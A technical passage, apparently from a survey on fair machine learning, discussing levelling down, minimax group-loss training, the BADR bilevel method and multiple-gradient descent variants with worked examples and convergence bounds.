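If λ is below ½, both group losses have positive weights, so no model can dominate the solution on group losses. At λ = ½, the better-off group's loss drops out and the objective depends only on the worse-off group's loss. Above ½, the better-off group's loss has a negative weight, so the objective improves when predictions for that group get worse. With λ = 1, model A scores 0.25 and model B scores 0.20, so minimising the objective selects B. For groups of unequal size, the threshold is the better-off group's share of the population instead of ½.

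A constraint on the gap can do the same through its Lagrange multiplier μ. Where the gap is positive, the KKT conditions give

(½ + μ) ∇L_high + (½ − μ) ∇L_low = 0.

If μ is above ½, the two gradients point in the same direction, and unless both are zero, a small step would lower both groups' losses. The step would violate the constraint, however, because L_low would fall faster than L_high and widen the gap. An exact solution of the constrained problem can therefore be Pareto optimal for average loss and gap even though both groups' losses could be lower.

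### Levelling down

Philosophers and lawyers use the term "levelling down" for reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that common fairness methods do this by default. They object most strongly where one group's loss brings no gain to another.

Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can first change the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. At some point, further changes would cause too many false alarms, and part of the gap in missed cases remains. The developer can still close it by changing uncertain "high risk" predictions for white patients to "low risk". This leaves more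 white patients with undetected cancer and helps no Black patients.

A method that maximises accuracy subject to equality will often take that last step because it reduces accuracy only slightly. Both groups contain low-confidence predictions, which can be changed with little loss of accuracy. Raising one group all the way to the other's level would require changing higher-confidence predictions.

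Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, with deeper decision trees than the original. The example applies the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues to census income data. For each of three fairness measures, the method closed the gap partly by raising the disadvantaged group's rate and partly by lowering the advantaged group's. They concede that this does not prove levelling down in their strict sense, because the advantaged group's loss may have been necessary for the other group's gain. They blame standard reporting practice, which gives the gap but not each group's rate.

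The evidence from Zietlow and colleagues is stronger because they compared each group's accuracy with its accuracy under an ordinary model. They tested existing fairness methods on CelebA, using networks that recognise attributes such as eyeglasses in photographs of faces, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Every method they tested lowered average accuracy over 13 attributes for both groups, including the group for which the ordinary model was less accurate.

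They attribute this to large networks fitting their training data almost perfectly, which leaves every group's training error, and the gap between groups, close to zero. Differences appear only on new images, where they depend on how well the network generalises. A penalty calculated on the training data therefore has almost no error to shift from one group to another, but it can still shrink the gap on new data by making the network worse for every group.

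Extra training data, in the form of synthetic images, did help. With 10,000 real training images, accuracy for the worse-off group rose from 85.7% to 85.9% and overall accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%, while the equal opportunity gap widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. These gains are small, but a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected a model that was better for the worse-off group. When Zietlow and colleagues split the data into four groups by gender and true label and trained on 160,000 images, there was a trade-off again. Directing the synthetic images at the weakest group raised its accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%.

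### The value of equality in itself

Whether a developer should ever choose B over A depends on how much equality matters. Strict egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, so they can prefer B. Mittelstadt and colleagues report that few philosophers hold this view. It implies that abolishing public housing would make things better in one respect, because nobody would then have more of it than anyone else.

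Pluralist egalitarians, who value equality alongside other goods such as welfare, are more common. A pluralist can judge B better than A in one respect but worse overall, or can prefer B if the gap is wide and closing it reduces welfare only slightly. Using average loss and unfairness as the objectives suits this position because equality is a separate objective. Using the loss of each group fits the person-affecting view, on which one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for someone.

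Equality can also be worth a sacrifice because of its effects. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept some levelling down where people compete for a scarce resource. For example, a college that has always overfunded men's sports may be unable to fund women's sports equally without cutting the men's budget. They also describe how Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences during a legal dispute over same-sex marriage. Supporters of same-sex couples welcomed this as a temporary show of solidarity. When Jackson, Mississippi, had to desegregate its public swimming pools, it closed them instead, which expressed contempt for its Black residents.

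Cancer screening has no fixed supply of accuracy to divide between groups, so missing more cancers in men does not help find more in women. Lending can be different, because a bank with limited funds may have to refuse one applicant to accept another.

The remedy Mittelstadt and colleagues propose is still a constraint, but it sets a minimum standard for every group instead of limiting the difference between groups. Suppose the developer minimises the average loss while requiring each group's loss to be at most c. No model can dominate the exact solution on group losses, because such a model would meet the same requirement with a lower average loss, and the exact solution already has the lowest. Levelling down therefore comes from constraining the difference between groups, not from using constraints in general.

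### Minimising the worst group's loss

Many models lie on the front of group losses, and some treat the groups very unequally, as model C does. Researchers who use group losses therefore need another rule to choose among these models.

In *What is Fair?*, Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019) compare each group's accuracy with the best accuracy achievable for that group alone. If a model's accuracy on group g is f_g and the best achievable is f*_g, the group's "Pareto error" is 1 − f_g/f*_g. They choose the Pareto-efficient model whose Pareto errors vary least between groups. In their synthetic example, the best achievable accuracies are 83% for group a and 77% for group b. The best classifier with equal accuracy for both groups is 60% accurate, while their method picks one that is 71% accurate for group a and 63% for group b. This reduces the Pareto error from 0.28 to 0.14 for group a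 and from 0.22 to 0.18 for group b.

To train such a model, they estimate each f*_g by training on that group alone, then add the size and variance of the Pareto errors to the usual loss as a penalty. They update f*_g whenever the joint model beats it. Under convexity and a strong assumption about how far accuracy and equality conflict, they prove that the resulting model is at least as accurate for every group as any strictly equal classifier. Outside those conditions, a heavy weight on the variance could reintroduce levelling down, because worsening the model's performance on a well-served group can reduce the variance. Their measure also allows lower accuracy for a group with poor data, since it compares the model's performance on each group with the best that group's data allow.

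Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, choose the model on the front whose worst group loss is lowest. They prove that no model with equal group losses can be better for any group than this minimax model. If a model gives every group the same loss c, its worst group loss is c. The minimax model's worst group loss is at most c, so every group's loss under it is also at most c. A policymaker who insists on equality can start from the minimax model and worsen it for the better-off groups.

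Their algorithm, APStar, trains a model on a weighted sum of the group losses. It then shifts weight towards the groups whose loss is at or above the lowest worst-group loss found so far, and trains again.

Martinez and colleagues tested minimax training on hospital notes, predicting which intensive-care patients would die. They formed eight groups from age, ethnicity and whether the patient survived. Ordinary training was 89.5% accurate overall but only 19.0% accurate for the worst-off group. Minimax training was 76.2% accurate overall and 72.6% for the worst-off group. When they adjusted the minimax model's decisions to equalise accuracy, the largest accuracy gap between groups fell from 17.1 to 11.4 points, but overall accuracy fell to 72.4% and the worst-off group's accuracy did not improve. Much of the improvement over ordinary training probably came from including survival in the grouping,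 because the ordinary model did badly on patients who died. On census income data grouped by sex, minimax logistic regression raised the worst-off group's accuracy only from 80.5% to 81.0%.

### Does minimax training guarantee Pareto efficiency?

Martinez and colleagues search only the Pareto front, so their solution is Pareto optimal by definition. Later researchers dropped that restriction and minimised the worst group loss over all models. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) justifies this with a proposition that every minimax solution is Pareto efficient if the group losses are convex.

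The proposition is too strong as stated. A counterexample is a model with one parameter w and the convex group losses L₀ = 1 and L₁ = w². The worst loss is never below 1, and it equals 1 for every w from −1 to 1. So w = 1 is a minimax solution, with losses of 1 and 1, but w = 0 dominates it, with losses of 1 and 0.

A minimax solution is Pareto optimal if it is unique, even when the group losses are not convex. Any model that dominated it would have a worst group loss no higher than its own, and so would be a second minimax solution. Strict convexity of every group loss is also enough. If a model dominated a minimax solution, averaging the two models' parameters would give a third model with a strictly lower loss than the minimax solution for every group, which is a contradiction. Without either condition, a minimax solution is guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto optimal. The gap in the proposition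 does not affect Tanji's experiments, because their regularisation term makes every group loss strictly convex.

*Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) proves a result in the other direction, that a weakly Pareto-optimal model is minimax optimal if it also balances the objectives in a specified way. In the simplest case, all the losses are equal, so any model with a lower worst loss would be strictly better for every group, which weak Pareto optimality rules out.

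### Fairness constraints and group welfare

A low group loss means accurate predictions, but the people in the group do not always want accuracy. An applicant who would default may still want the loan. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) therefore measure a group's welfare by the share of its members that the classifier accepts. They study support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, under Zafar's limit on covariance.

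Hu and Chen prove that from any binding limit on unfairness above zero, the developer can tighten the limit without raising either group's acceptance rate. For some limits, tightening can lower both rates. This is possible because parity depends only on the gap between the rates. Rates of 38% and 35% are closer to parity than 60% and 40%, even though both groups get fewer loans. Hu and Chen conclude that always preferring the "fairer" classifier violates the Pareto principle of welfare economics, which forbids choosing an option that everyone likes less. Their theorems do not show that such cases are typical.

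The result also assumes that everyone benefits from acceptance. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) allows people to value decisions differently and finds that a fairness constraint can hurt the disadvantaged group when the regulator misjudges people's preferences. The constraint helps that group if the same group is disadvantaged under both the regulator's assumptions and people's real preferences.

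In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove a broader result about fairness definitions based on cause and effect. Some of these definitions restrict how a person's race or gender may influence a decision, and others compare outcomes under decisions that nobody made. For almost every population (exceptions have probability zero), policies that satisfy such definitions are strongly Pareto dominated. In college admissions, for example, everyone who favours both academic preparation and diversity, or favours one and is neutral about the other, would prefer some other policy. One prominent definition requires the college to admit all applicants with the same probability. But the objectives here are stakeholders' preferences about who gets in, and somebody who values causal fairness for its own sake could still favour the constrained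 policy.

### BADR: choosing the fairest model on the group-loss front

Minimax training picks one model from the group-loss front, and another model on the front may have a lower unfairness score. Tanji and colleagues designed BADR (Bilevel Adaptive Rescalarisation) to search the front for the model that does best on any score the developer chooses. It solves one optimisation problem inside another:

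choose weights λ to minimise U(θ_λ), where θ_λ minimises Σₐ λₐ Lₐ(θ)

Here Lₐ is the loss of group a, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The inner problem keeps the model on the group-loss front, and the outer problem moves it along the front towards a lower unfairness score U.

Retraining the model for every change of weights would be slow, so BADR-GD, the basic algorithm, updates everything together. Each round uses the values from the previous one:

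1. θ ← θ − τ Σₐ λₐ ∇Lₐ(θ)
2. v ← v − ρ [∇U(θ) + Σₐ λₐ ∇²Lₐ(θ) v]
3. λₐ ← λₐ − γ ∇Lₐ(θ) · v for each group, after which the algorithm moves λ to the nearest valid set of weights.

τ, ρ and γ are step sizes. The θ update is gradient descent on the weighted loss. The vector v is used to estimate how changing the weights would affect unfairness through the trained model. At the inner solution, the weighted gradients sum to zero. Differentiating that equation shows that a small increase in λₐ changes U at the rate ∇Lₐ · v, where v is minus the inverse of the second-derivative matrix of the weighted loss, times ∇U. The v update approaches this value without inverting the matrix. If the rate is positive, more weight on group a would increase unfairness, so the algorithm reduces that weight.

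The convergence theorem for BADR-GD bounds an error that combines the squared size of the projected gradient with respect to the weights and the squared distance between θ and the exact inner solution. Averaged over T rounds, this combined error is at most a constant divided by T, or O(1/T).

The theorem requires the weighted loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed quadratic. Regularised linear and logistic regression on bounded data qualify, but neural networks generally do not. The unfairness score must be smooth, so a raw gap in acceptance rates must be replaced with a smooth surrogate. Even then, the theorem guarantees only a stationary choice of weights. Tanji's plots show several local minima along the front, so the proof does not support Tanji's description of the result as the "optimal" Pareto-efficient model. For BADR-SGD, a version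 that estimates gradients from samples, the bound includes noise terms that more rounds alone do not remove.

To motivate their method, Tanji and colleagues trained logistic regression with a fairness penalty on three subsets of ACSEmployment, a US census dataset for predicting who has a job. The penalty was based on "individual fairness", a score that compares predictions for similar people in different groups, in this case men and women. In all three subsets, strengthening the penalty moved the model well away from the group-loss front, so other models had lower losses for both men and women. The penalised models can still be Pareto optimal when the objectives are accuracy and unfairness, because any exact minimum of a weighted sum of the objectives is Pareto optimal.

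They then compared BADR with four other ways of choosing a model on the group-loss front. The classification results below are averages over 102 datasets and use individual fairness as the score. The regression results are averages over 40 runs on four datasets and use demographic parity. RMSE is root-mean-square error. Lower values are better in every column except accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Unfairness (classification) | RMSE | Unfairness (regression) |
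|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADR | 76.3% | 0.295 | 2.56 | 0.867 |
| Uniform sampling | 76.4% | 0.343 | 2.51 | 1.097 |
| Balanced sampling | 76.3% | 0.347 | 2.52 | 1.094 |
| Minimax | 76.3% | 0.337 | 2.53 | 1.073 |
| Fairest model trained on one group | 75.9% | 0.318 | 2.68 | 1.024 |

Compared with uniform sampling, BADR reduced unfairness on new data by 14% in classification, with almost no drop in accuracy, and by 21% in regression, with a 2% higher RMSE. It therefore seems worthwhile to consider the score when choosing a point on the front. But all five methods stay on the group-loss front, so the comparison doesn't show how much fairer a constrained or penalised model could be, or how much each group's loss would increase.

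Restricting the choice to the front can also rule out the fairness that a developer wants. If A, B and C were the only models available, BADR could not bring the gap below A's 10 points, and a regulator who required a gap of 5 would have to accept B. The perfect lender from the earlier loan example has zero loss for both groups, so it dominates every lender that makes a mistake. BADR would have to choose it whatever the unfairness score, even though it violates demographic parity. This choice may be acceptable if the training labels are reliable, but it is harder to defend if they reflect past bias. Martinez and colleagues restrict their method to trustworthy labels.

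## How does multiple-gradient descent improve accuracy and fairness together?

A training step that lowers one objective can raise another, whether the objectives are the loss and an unfairness score or the losses of separate groups. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) combines the objectives' gradients into a step that lowers every objective, whenever such a step exists.

Chen (2026), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, credits the combined direction to Mukai's 1980 work and two later papers, Fliege and Svaiter's *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization* (2000) and Désidéri's *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (2012). Fliege and Svaiter stressed that nobody has to weight or rank the objectives in advance. Désidéri worked on engineering design, and his first report on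 the method, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)* (2009), presents it as a "cooperative" phase in which every criterion improves. When the criteria can no longer all improve together, the engineer can either stop or start a competitive phase that trades them against each other.

### The search for a common direction

Let gᵢ be the gradient of objective i at the current parameters, and let d be a proposed change to those parameters. If the change is small, objective i changes by about gᵢ · d, the sum of the products of matching entries. A negative value means that the objective falls. MGDA chooses d to make the worst of these changes as negative as possible, with a charge for the length of d, written ‖d‖:

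minimise over d: maxᵢ (gᵢ · d) + ½‖d‖²

Without the penalty on the length of d, doubling a d that improves every objective would double the predicted improvement, so there would be no best choice. With a single objective whose gradient is g, the solution is d = −g, which is ordinary gradient descent.

Setting d = 0 makes the expression zero, so its minimum is never positive. The minimum is negative exactly when some direction lowers every objective at first order. If there is no such direction, the model is Pareto stationary and the solution is d = 0.

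### The shortest average of the gradients

The maximum makes this problem awkward to solve directly. Fliege, Vaz and Vicente (2018), in *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization*, replace it with a number β that is at least as large as every predicted change:

minimise β + ½‖d‖² subject to gᵢ · d ≤ β for every i

As with a fairness constraint, each inequality gets a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0. Adding the constraints to the objective gives

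β + ½‖d‖² + Σ λᵢ (gᵢ · d − β).

At the solution, the derivative with respect to β is zero, so the multipliers add up to 1. The derivative with respect to d is also zero, so d = −Σ λᵢgᵢ. The step therefore goes against a weighted average of the gradients. Substituting these results back leaves −½‖Σ λᵢgᵢ‖², which the best multipliers make as large as possible. That gives the dual problem:

minimise over λ: ‖Σ λᵢgᵢ‖², with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1

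The possible weighted averages of the gradients form their convex hull. For two gradients drawn as arrows from the origin, the hull is the line segment between their tips. MGDA finds the point p in the hull closest to the origin and sets d = −p. If the hull contains the origin, then p = 0 and the model is Pareto stationary.

The dual is much smaller than the original problem. It has only one unknown per objective, while d has an entry for every parameter of the neural network, which may have millions.

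### Why every objective falls

The proof that d lowers every objective uses only the fact that p is the shortest vector in the hull. The hull contains the whole segment from p to any gradient gᵢ, so no point on that segment is shorter than p. For t between 0 and 1,

‖p + t(gᵢ − p)‖² = ‖p‖² + 2t p · (gᵢ − p) + t²‖gᵢ − p‖² ≥ ‖p‖².

Subtracting ‖p‖², dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives p · (gᵢ − p) ≥ 0, so gᵢ · p ≥ ‖p‖². Since d = −p,

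gᵢ · d ≤ −‖d‖² for every objective i.

Every objective therefore falls at a rate of at least ‖d‖². Chen proves the inequality in this form. Fliege and colleagues instead compare the solution with d = 0, which guarantees only half that rate. The KKT conditions also imply that every objective with a positive weight falls at exactly the rate ‖d‖², while an objective with zero weight may fall faster.

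This rate is the slope at the current point, so too large a step can still overshoot. Suppose no gradient changes by more than C per unit of distance. A step of size η then lowers every objective by at least η(1 − Cη/2)‖d‖², which is positive if η is below 2/C. Developers rarely know C, so Fliege and colleagues start each step with η = 1 and halve it until every objective has fallen enough.

### A worked example with two gradients

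For two objectives, setting the derivative of the squared length to zero gives a formula for the weight on the loss. If g₁ is the gradient of the loss and g₂ the gradient of the unfairness score,

λ₁ = g₂ · (g₂ − g₁) / ‖g₂ − g₁‖²,

and the weight on unfairness is 1 − λ₁. If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, MGDA uses 0 or 1, and the shorter gradient gets all the weight.

Take a model with two parameters, a loss gradient of (2, 0) and an unfairness gradient of (−1, 1). The gradients conflict, because a step against the loss gradient alone would raise unfairness. The difference g₂ − g₁ is (−3, 1), so λ₁ = 4/10 = 0.4. The combined gradient is 0.4 × (2, 0) + 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (0.2, 0.6), whose squared length is 0.4. Both objectives fall at that rate. Other weights give these results:

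| Weight on loss | Weight on unfairness | Combined gradient | Change in loss | Change in unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | (−0.1, 0.7) | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.4 (MGDA) | 0.6 | (0.2, 0.6) | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | (1.1, 0.3) | −2.2 | +0.8 |

The changes are per unit of step size. Equal weights leave unfairness unchanged at first order, and weights of 0.7 on the loss and 0.3 on unfairness raise it. Both objectives fall only if the weight on the loss is between ⅓ and ½. That range moves as the gradients change during training, so a developer cannot expect weights fixed in advance to stay inside it. MGDA stays inside the range by recalculating the weights at every step, but here it lowers the loss less than half as fast as equal weights do.

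### Small gradients get most of the weight

Liu and Vicente (2021), in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization*, object to weighted sums partly because good weights are hard to choose when the objectives differ in magnitude. MGDA chooses the weights automatically, but its direction still depends on the magnitudes. It uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients, so an objective with a small gradient tends to get a large weight.

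In the toy problem with two dips, the slope at x = 2 is 0.736 for the loss and only 0.0007 for the unfairness score. Both slopes are positive, so moving left lowers both objectives. MGDA follows the shortest weighted average of the two slopes, which here is just the smaller slope, so it moves by only 0.0007 times the step size. With a step size of 1, it takes more than 250 steps to get close to x = 1. Gradient descent on the loss alone covers almost three-quarters of the distance from x = 2 to x = 1 in its first step.

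The units of each objective also affect the update. Suppose the developer in the worked example keeps the same model and applicants but measures the gap in percentage points instead of as a fraction. The unfairness gradient becomes (−100, 100), and the weights change from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.99 and 0.01. The loss now falls at a rate of 1.96, while unfairness, converted back to a fraction, falls at only 0.02.

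The usual remedy is to normalise the gradients by dividing each gᵢ by a positive number cᵢ before finding the shortest average. The inequality then guarantees that objective i falls at a rate of at least cᵢ‖d‖², so the step still lowers every objective. *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) for Pareto-Front Identification* reports that tests on an engineering simulation showed that scaling is important and led to a revised normalisation.

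A developer can divide each gradient by its length. In the worked example, the weights on the normalised gradients are then ½ and ½, and the loss and unfairness fall at rates of 0.29 and 0.21, whatever the units. The developer must apply these weights to the normalised gradients, because applying them to the original gradients gives the equal-weight step, which leaves unfairness unchanged.

Dividing each gradient by its length also has a drawback. An objective's gradient normally shrinks as the objective nears its minimum, but the normalised gradient always has length 1. The steps may therefore stay long when they should shorten, unless the developer reduces the step size.

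### Kamani's Pareto descent

Kamani and colleagues apply the idea to fairness in an algorithm called Pareto descent optimisation (PDO). Like BADR, it is a bilevel method. The inner problem finds the weights that give the shortest average of the normalised gradients, and the outer problem minimises the objectives' weighted sum with those weights. In practice, each round of PDO has three parts:

1. Compute the normalised gradient of every objective.
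2. Improve the weights by several steps of gradient descent on the squared length of the average, moving them to the nearest valid set after each step.
3. Move the model's parameters against the weighted average.

The third part treats the weights as fixed, although they depend on the parameters. Each round is therefore an MGDA step with approximate weights, and the approximation must be close. In the worked example, an error of 0.1 in the weight on the loss is enough to stop unfairness from falling.

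PDO compares every pair of groups, so it has 11 objectives for five groups and would have 46 for ten. Equalised odds doubles the number of comparisons, so it would need 21 objectives for five groups.

Small gradients are a particular risk with so many pairs. The gradient of ½(Lᵢ⁺ − Lⱼ⁺)² is the gap Lᵢ⁺ − Lⱼ⁺ times the difference between the two groups' gradients, so it shrinks as the gap closes. Without normalisation, one pair with nearly equal losses could receive most of the weight and slow progress on the rest. If the two losses are equal, the pair's gradient is zero, so the shortest weighted average of the gradients is also zero and training stops, even if the other gaps are wide.

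Kamani and colleagues argue that the inner problem is quick to solve because it is strongly convex whenever there are fewer objectives than parameters. But strong convexity fails with three or more groups. With five groups, for example, the ten pairwise gradients are combinations of four differences between group gradients, so many different weights can produce the same average. The shortest average is still unique, so the mistake weakens their argument about speed but does not change the direction of the step.

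### Padh's model-agnostic method

PDO compares losses, but Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, approximate the acceptance rates themselves. Their method, MAMO-fair, replaces the yes-or-no decision for an applicant with score s by

t(s) = tanh(3 · max(0, s)).

The value t is 0 for anyone the model rejects and rises quickly towards 1 for those it accepts. At a score of 0.1 it is 0.29, and at a score of 1 it is 0.995. The surrogate for the demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' averages of t. The developer needs to minimise the absolute value or the square of this difference, because minimising the signed difference would push the model past parity to favouring the other group.

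In the earlier example of eight applicants, where the covariance surrogate was zero despite a real gap of 0.5, the tanh surrogate gives 0.496. A multiplier larger than 3 would match the real gap more closely, but the gradient would behave worse. Padh and colleagues chose 3 by experiment.

The gradient of the surrogate depends mainly on accepted applicants close to the threshold. Someone with a score of 0.1 affects it about 90 times as much as someone with a score of 1, and rejected applicants do not affect it at all. The gradient can therefore push accepted members of the favoured group towards rejection, but it does not directly raise the scores of rejected members of the other group. They may benefit only indirectly, because changing the model's parameters usually changes everyone's score. This seems to make levelling down possible.

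A model that rejects everybody has no fairness gap, and the gradient of the fairness surrogate is zero there, so plain MGDA would stop. To avoid such trivial solutions, Padh and colleagues add 0.1 times the loss to the fairness objective. The gradients of the two objectives then point the same way at that model, and training continues.

The added term also changes which trade-offs count as optimal. A model now counts as dominated if another model's loss is lower by at least ten times as much as its unfairness is higher. In effect, before training starts, the developer has ruled out the fairness improvements that increase the loss most relative to the unfairness they remove. The guarantee now covers the sum of unfairness and a tenth of the loss, so unfairness itself can rise during a step if the loss falls more than ten times as fast as that sum.

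For each batch of data, MAMO-fair computes the gradient of every objective, divides it by that objective's value at the start of training, finds the shortest weighted average of the results and takes a step. Dividing by the starting value cancels the units, so the step is the same whether the developer uses fractions or percentage points. The division does not help where an objective is nearly flat. At x = 2 in the toy problem, the loss is 0.632 and the unfairness almost 1, so the slopes become 1.16 and 0.0007, and the smaller one still determines the size of the step.

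"Model-agnostic" means the method works with any model trained by gradient descent, including neural networks. It can also handle several fairness requirements at once, with one extra objective for each. A developer who wants demographic parity for both race and gender, each with two groups, would have three objectives, one for accuracy and two for fairness.

### Other ways to combine gradients

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, have proposed many alternatives to MGDA. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, show that several of them solve the same kind of problem. Each looks for the step that maximises some average of the rates at which the objectives fall, with a charge for length:

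- The ordinary average gives equal weights.
- The geometric mean gives Nash-MTL, which treats the objectives as players in a bargaining game.
- The harmonic mean gives one version of FairGrad, a method based on rules for sharing resources.
- The minimum gives MGDA.

From the first to the last, the average depends more and more on the objective that is improving most slowly. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad instead removes from each the part that opposes the other, then averages the results.

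Applied to the gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1), and rescaled so that the weights add up to 1, the rules give:

| Rule | Weight on loss | Rate at which loss falls | Rate at which unfairness falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0 |
| PCGrad | 0.429 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.414 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| FairGrad (harmonic) | 0.408 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MGDA | 0.400 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

All of these rules except equal weights improve both objectives, but they divide the improvement differently. Nash-MTL does not depend on the units of the objectives. For two objectives, its update always points in the same direction as that of MGDA with gradients scaled to length 1.

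Hu and colleagues prove that a training method approaches Pareto stationarity, given suitable step sizes, if every step moves opposite to a weighted average of the objectives' gradients and raises no objective at first order. MGDA is one of many methods that meet this condition. The condition is not necessary, since gradient descent on a fixed weighted sum also approaches Pareto stationarity while sometimes raising one of the objectives. The main benefit of a common descent direction is therefore that no objective gets worse during training.

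With three or more objectives, some rules lose this property. PCGrad removes conflicts one pair at a time, and removing one can bring back another. Hu and colleagues give an example with three gradients where PCGrad's step raises one objective. The result can also depend on the order in which PCGrad handles the gradients. A related rule, UPGrad, avoids both problems by replacing each gradient with the closest direction that conflicts with none of them, then averaging the results. For two objectives, it is identical to PCGrad.

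MGDA can stall when there are many objectives. If two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, it gives each a weight of about ½, and the step almost vanishes even if the other objectives could improve substantially. Hu and colleagues demonstrate this in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A malicious participant can nearly halt training by submitting the reverse of someone else's gradient. Their variant, capped MGDA, limits the weight on any one gradient. This lets training continue under such an attack, but it no longer guarantees that every objective improves.

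### The cost of a step

A weighted sum needs only one gradient per step, because the developer can add the objectives before differentiating, while MGDA needs a separate gradient for each objective. With m objectives, each step takes about m backward passes (the stage of training that computes gradients) through a neural network and enough memory for m gradients, so two objectives roughly double this part of the work.

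Finding the weights adds little computation. MGDA needs only the dot products gᵢ · gⱼ, of which there are three for two objectives and 66 for eleven, and then solves for m unknown weights, one for each objective. Checking the step size by repeated halving takes more computation, because every trial requires new values for all the objectives.

PDO can avoid much of the extra work when there are many groups, because each pairwise gradient can be computed from two group gradients by subtraction and multiplication. With five groups, the eleven objectives (ten pairwise objectives and the overall loss) need only six backward passes, one for each group loss and one for the overall loss.

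## What do the convergence theorems guarantee?

If a small step can lower every objective, MGDA takes such a step, but this property does not show where training ends or how long it takes. Convergence theorems bound how far a model can be from a Pareto-stationary or Pareto-optimal one after a given number of steps. The simplest assume exact gradients, computed from all the training data.

### How quickly the steps shrink

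The usual measure of progress is ‖d‖, the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients. It is zero exactly when the model is Pareto stationary, and MGDA already computes it at every step.

A bound on ‖d‖ follows from the descent inequality. As before, C is the most that any objective's gradient can change per unit of distance. With a step size of 1/C, each step lowers every objective by at least ‖d‖²/(2C). If θ₀ is the starting model and θ_T the model after T steps, adding up the decreases gives, for every objective fᵢ,

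(‖d₀‖² + … + ‖d_{T−1}‖²) / (2C) ≤ fᵢ(θ₀) − fᵢ(θ_T).

The right-hand side cannot exceed the distance from the objective's starting value to its lowest possible value. Let Δ be the smallest such distance among the objectives. The smallest of T numbers is at most their average, so

smallest ‖d_t‖² so far ≤ 2CΔ/T.

Fliege and colleagues proved, without assuming convexity, that MGDA converges at the same rate as gradient descent on a single objective. The bound is on ‖d‖², so guaranteeing a ‖d‖ ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

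In the toy problem with two dips, C is 2. Starting from x = 2, Δ is 0.632, so the bound is 2.53/T, and about 25,000 steps are enough to guarantee that ‖d‖ has been 0.01 or less at least once. But a small ‖d‖ does not show that the model is close to the front. At x = 2, ‖d‖ is already only 0.0007. De Santis, Eichfelder and Porcelli (2026), in *Objective-Function Free Multi-Objective Optimization*, stop their experiments once ‖d‖ is 0.001 or less. Under that rule, training would end at x = 2 before the first step, although x = 1 has a loss of zero instead of 0.632 and slightly less unfairness.

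Neural networks may not have a single C that holds everywhere. In *MGDA Converges Under Generalized Smoothness, Provably*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured the curvature of the loss while training an image-segmentation network and found that it varied with the length of the gradient. They let C grow with that length and prove that a version of MGDA still reaches ‖d‖ ≤ ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε².

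### Stronger rates for convex objectives

With a single convex objective, researchers usually measure progress by how far its value is above the minimum. Several objectives have no common minimum, so Fliege and colleagues measured a weighted sum of them, using weights that the algorithm itself produces. Tanabe, Fukuda and Yamashita (2020), in *Convergence rates analysis of a multiobjective proximal gradient method*, object that this makes it hard to compare algorithms. They use a merit function that depends only on the model:

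u₀(θ) = the largest value, over all models θ′, of minᵢ [fᵢ(θ) − fᵢ(θ′)]

The value u₀(θ) is the largest margin by which another model beats θ on every objective at once. It is never negative and is zero exactly when θ is weakly Pareto optimal. Among the five loan models, B beats C by 0.02 on both error rate and gap, so u₀ is 0.02 for C. It is zero for E because no other model beats E on both. At x = 2 in the toy problem, u₀ is about 0.21, because moving to x ≈ 0.26 would lower both objectives by that much.

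For convex objectives and a step size η below 1/C, Tanabe and colleagues start from an inequality that holds for any comparison model y:

Σ λᵢ [fᵢ(θ_{t+1}) − fᵢ(y)] ≤ (‖θ_t − y‖² − ‖θ_{t+1} − y‖²) / (2η)

The λᵢ are MGDA's weights at step t. When they add up T steps, the intermediate distances cancel and leave at most ‖θ₀ − y‖²/(2η) on the right. No objective ever rises, so the final model is at least as good as every earlier one. A weighted average is also never smaller than its smallest entry. The final model therefore satisfies

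minᵢ [fᵢ(θ_T) − fᵢ(y)] ≤ ‖θ₀ − y‖² / (2ηT).

If R bounds the squared distance from the start to the models that matter for the comparison, u₀ is at most R/(2ηT). The rates for the three main cases are:

| Objectives | Quantity that shrinks | Bound after T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | smallest ‖d‖² so far | 2CΔ/T |
| Smooth and convex | u₀ | R/(2ηT) |
| Smooth and strongly convex | distance to some Pareto-optimal model | starting distance × (1 − ημ)^(T/2) |

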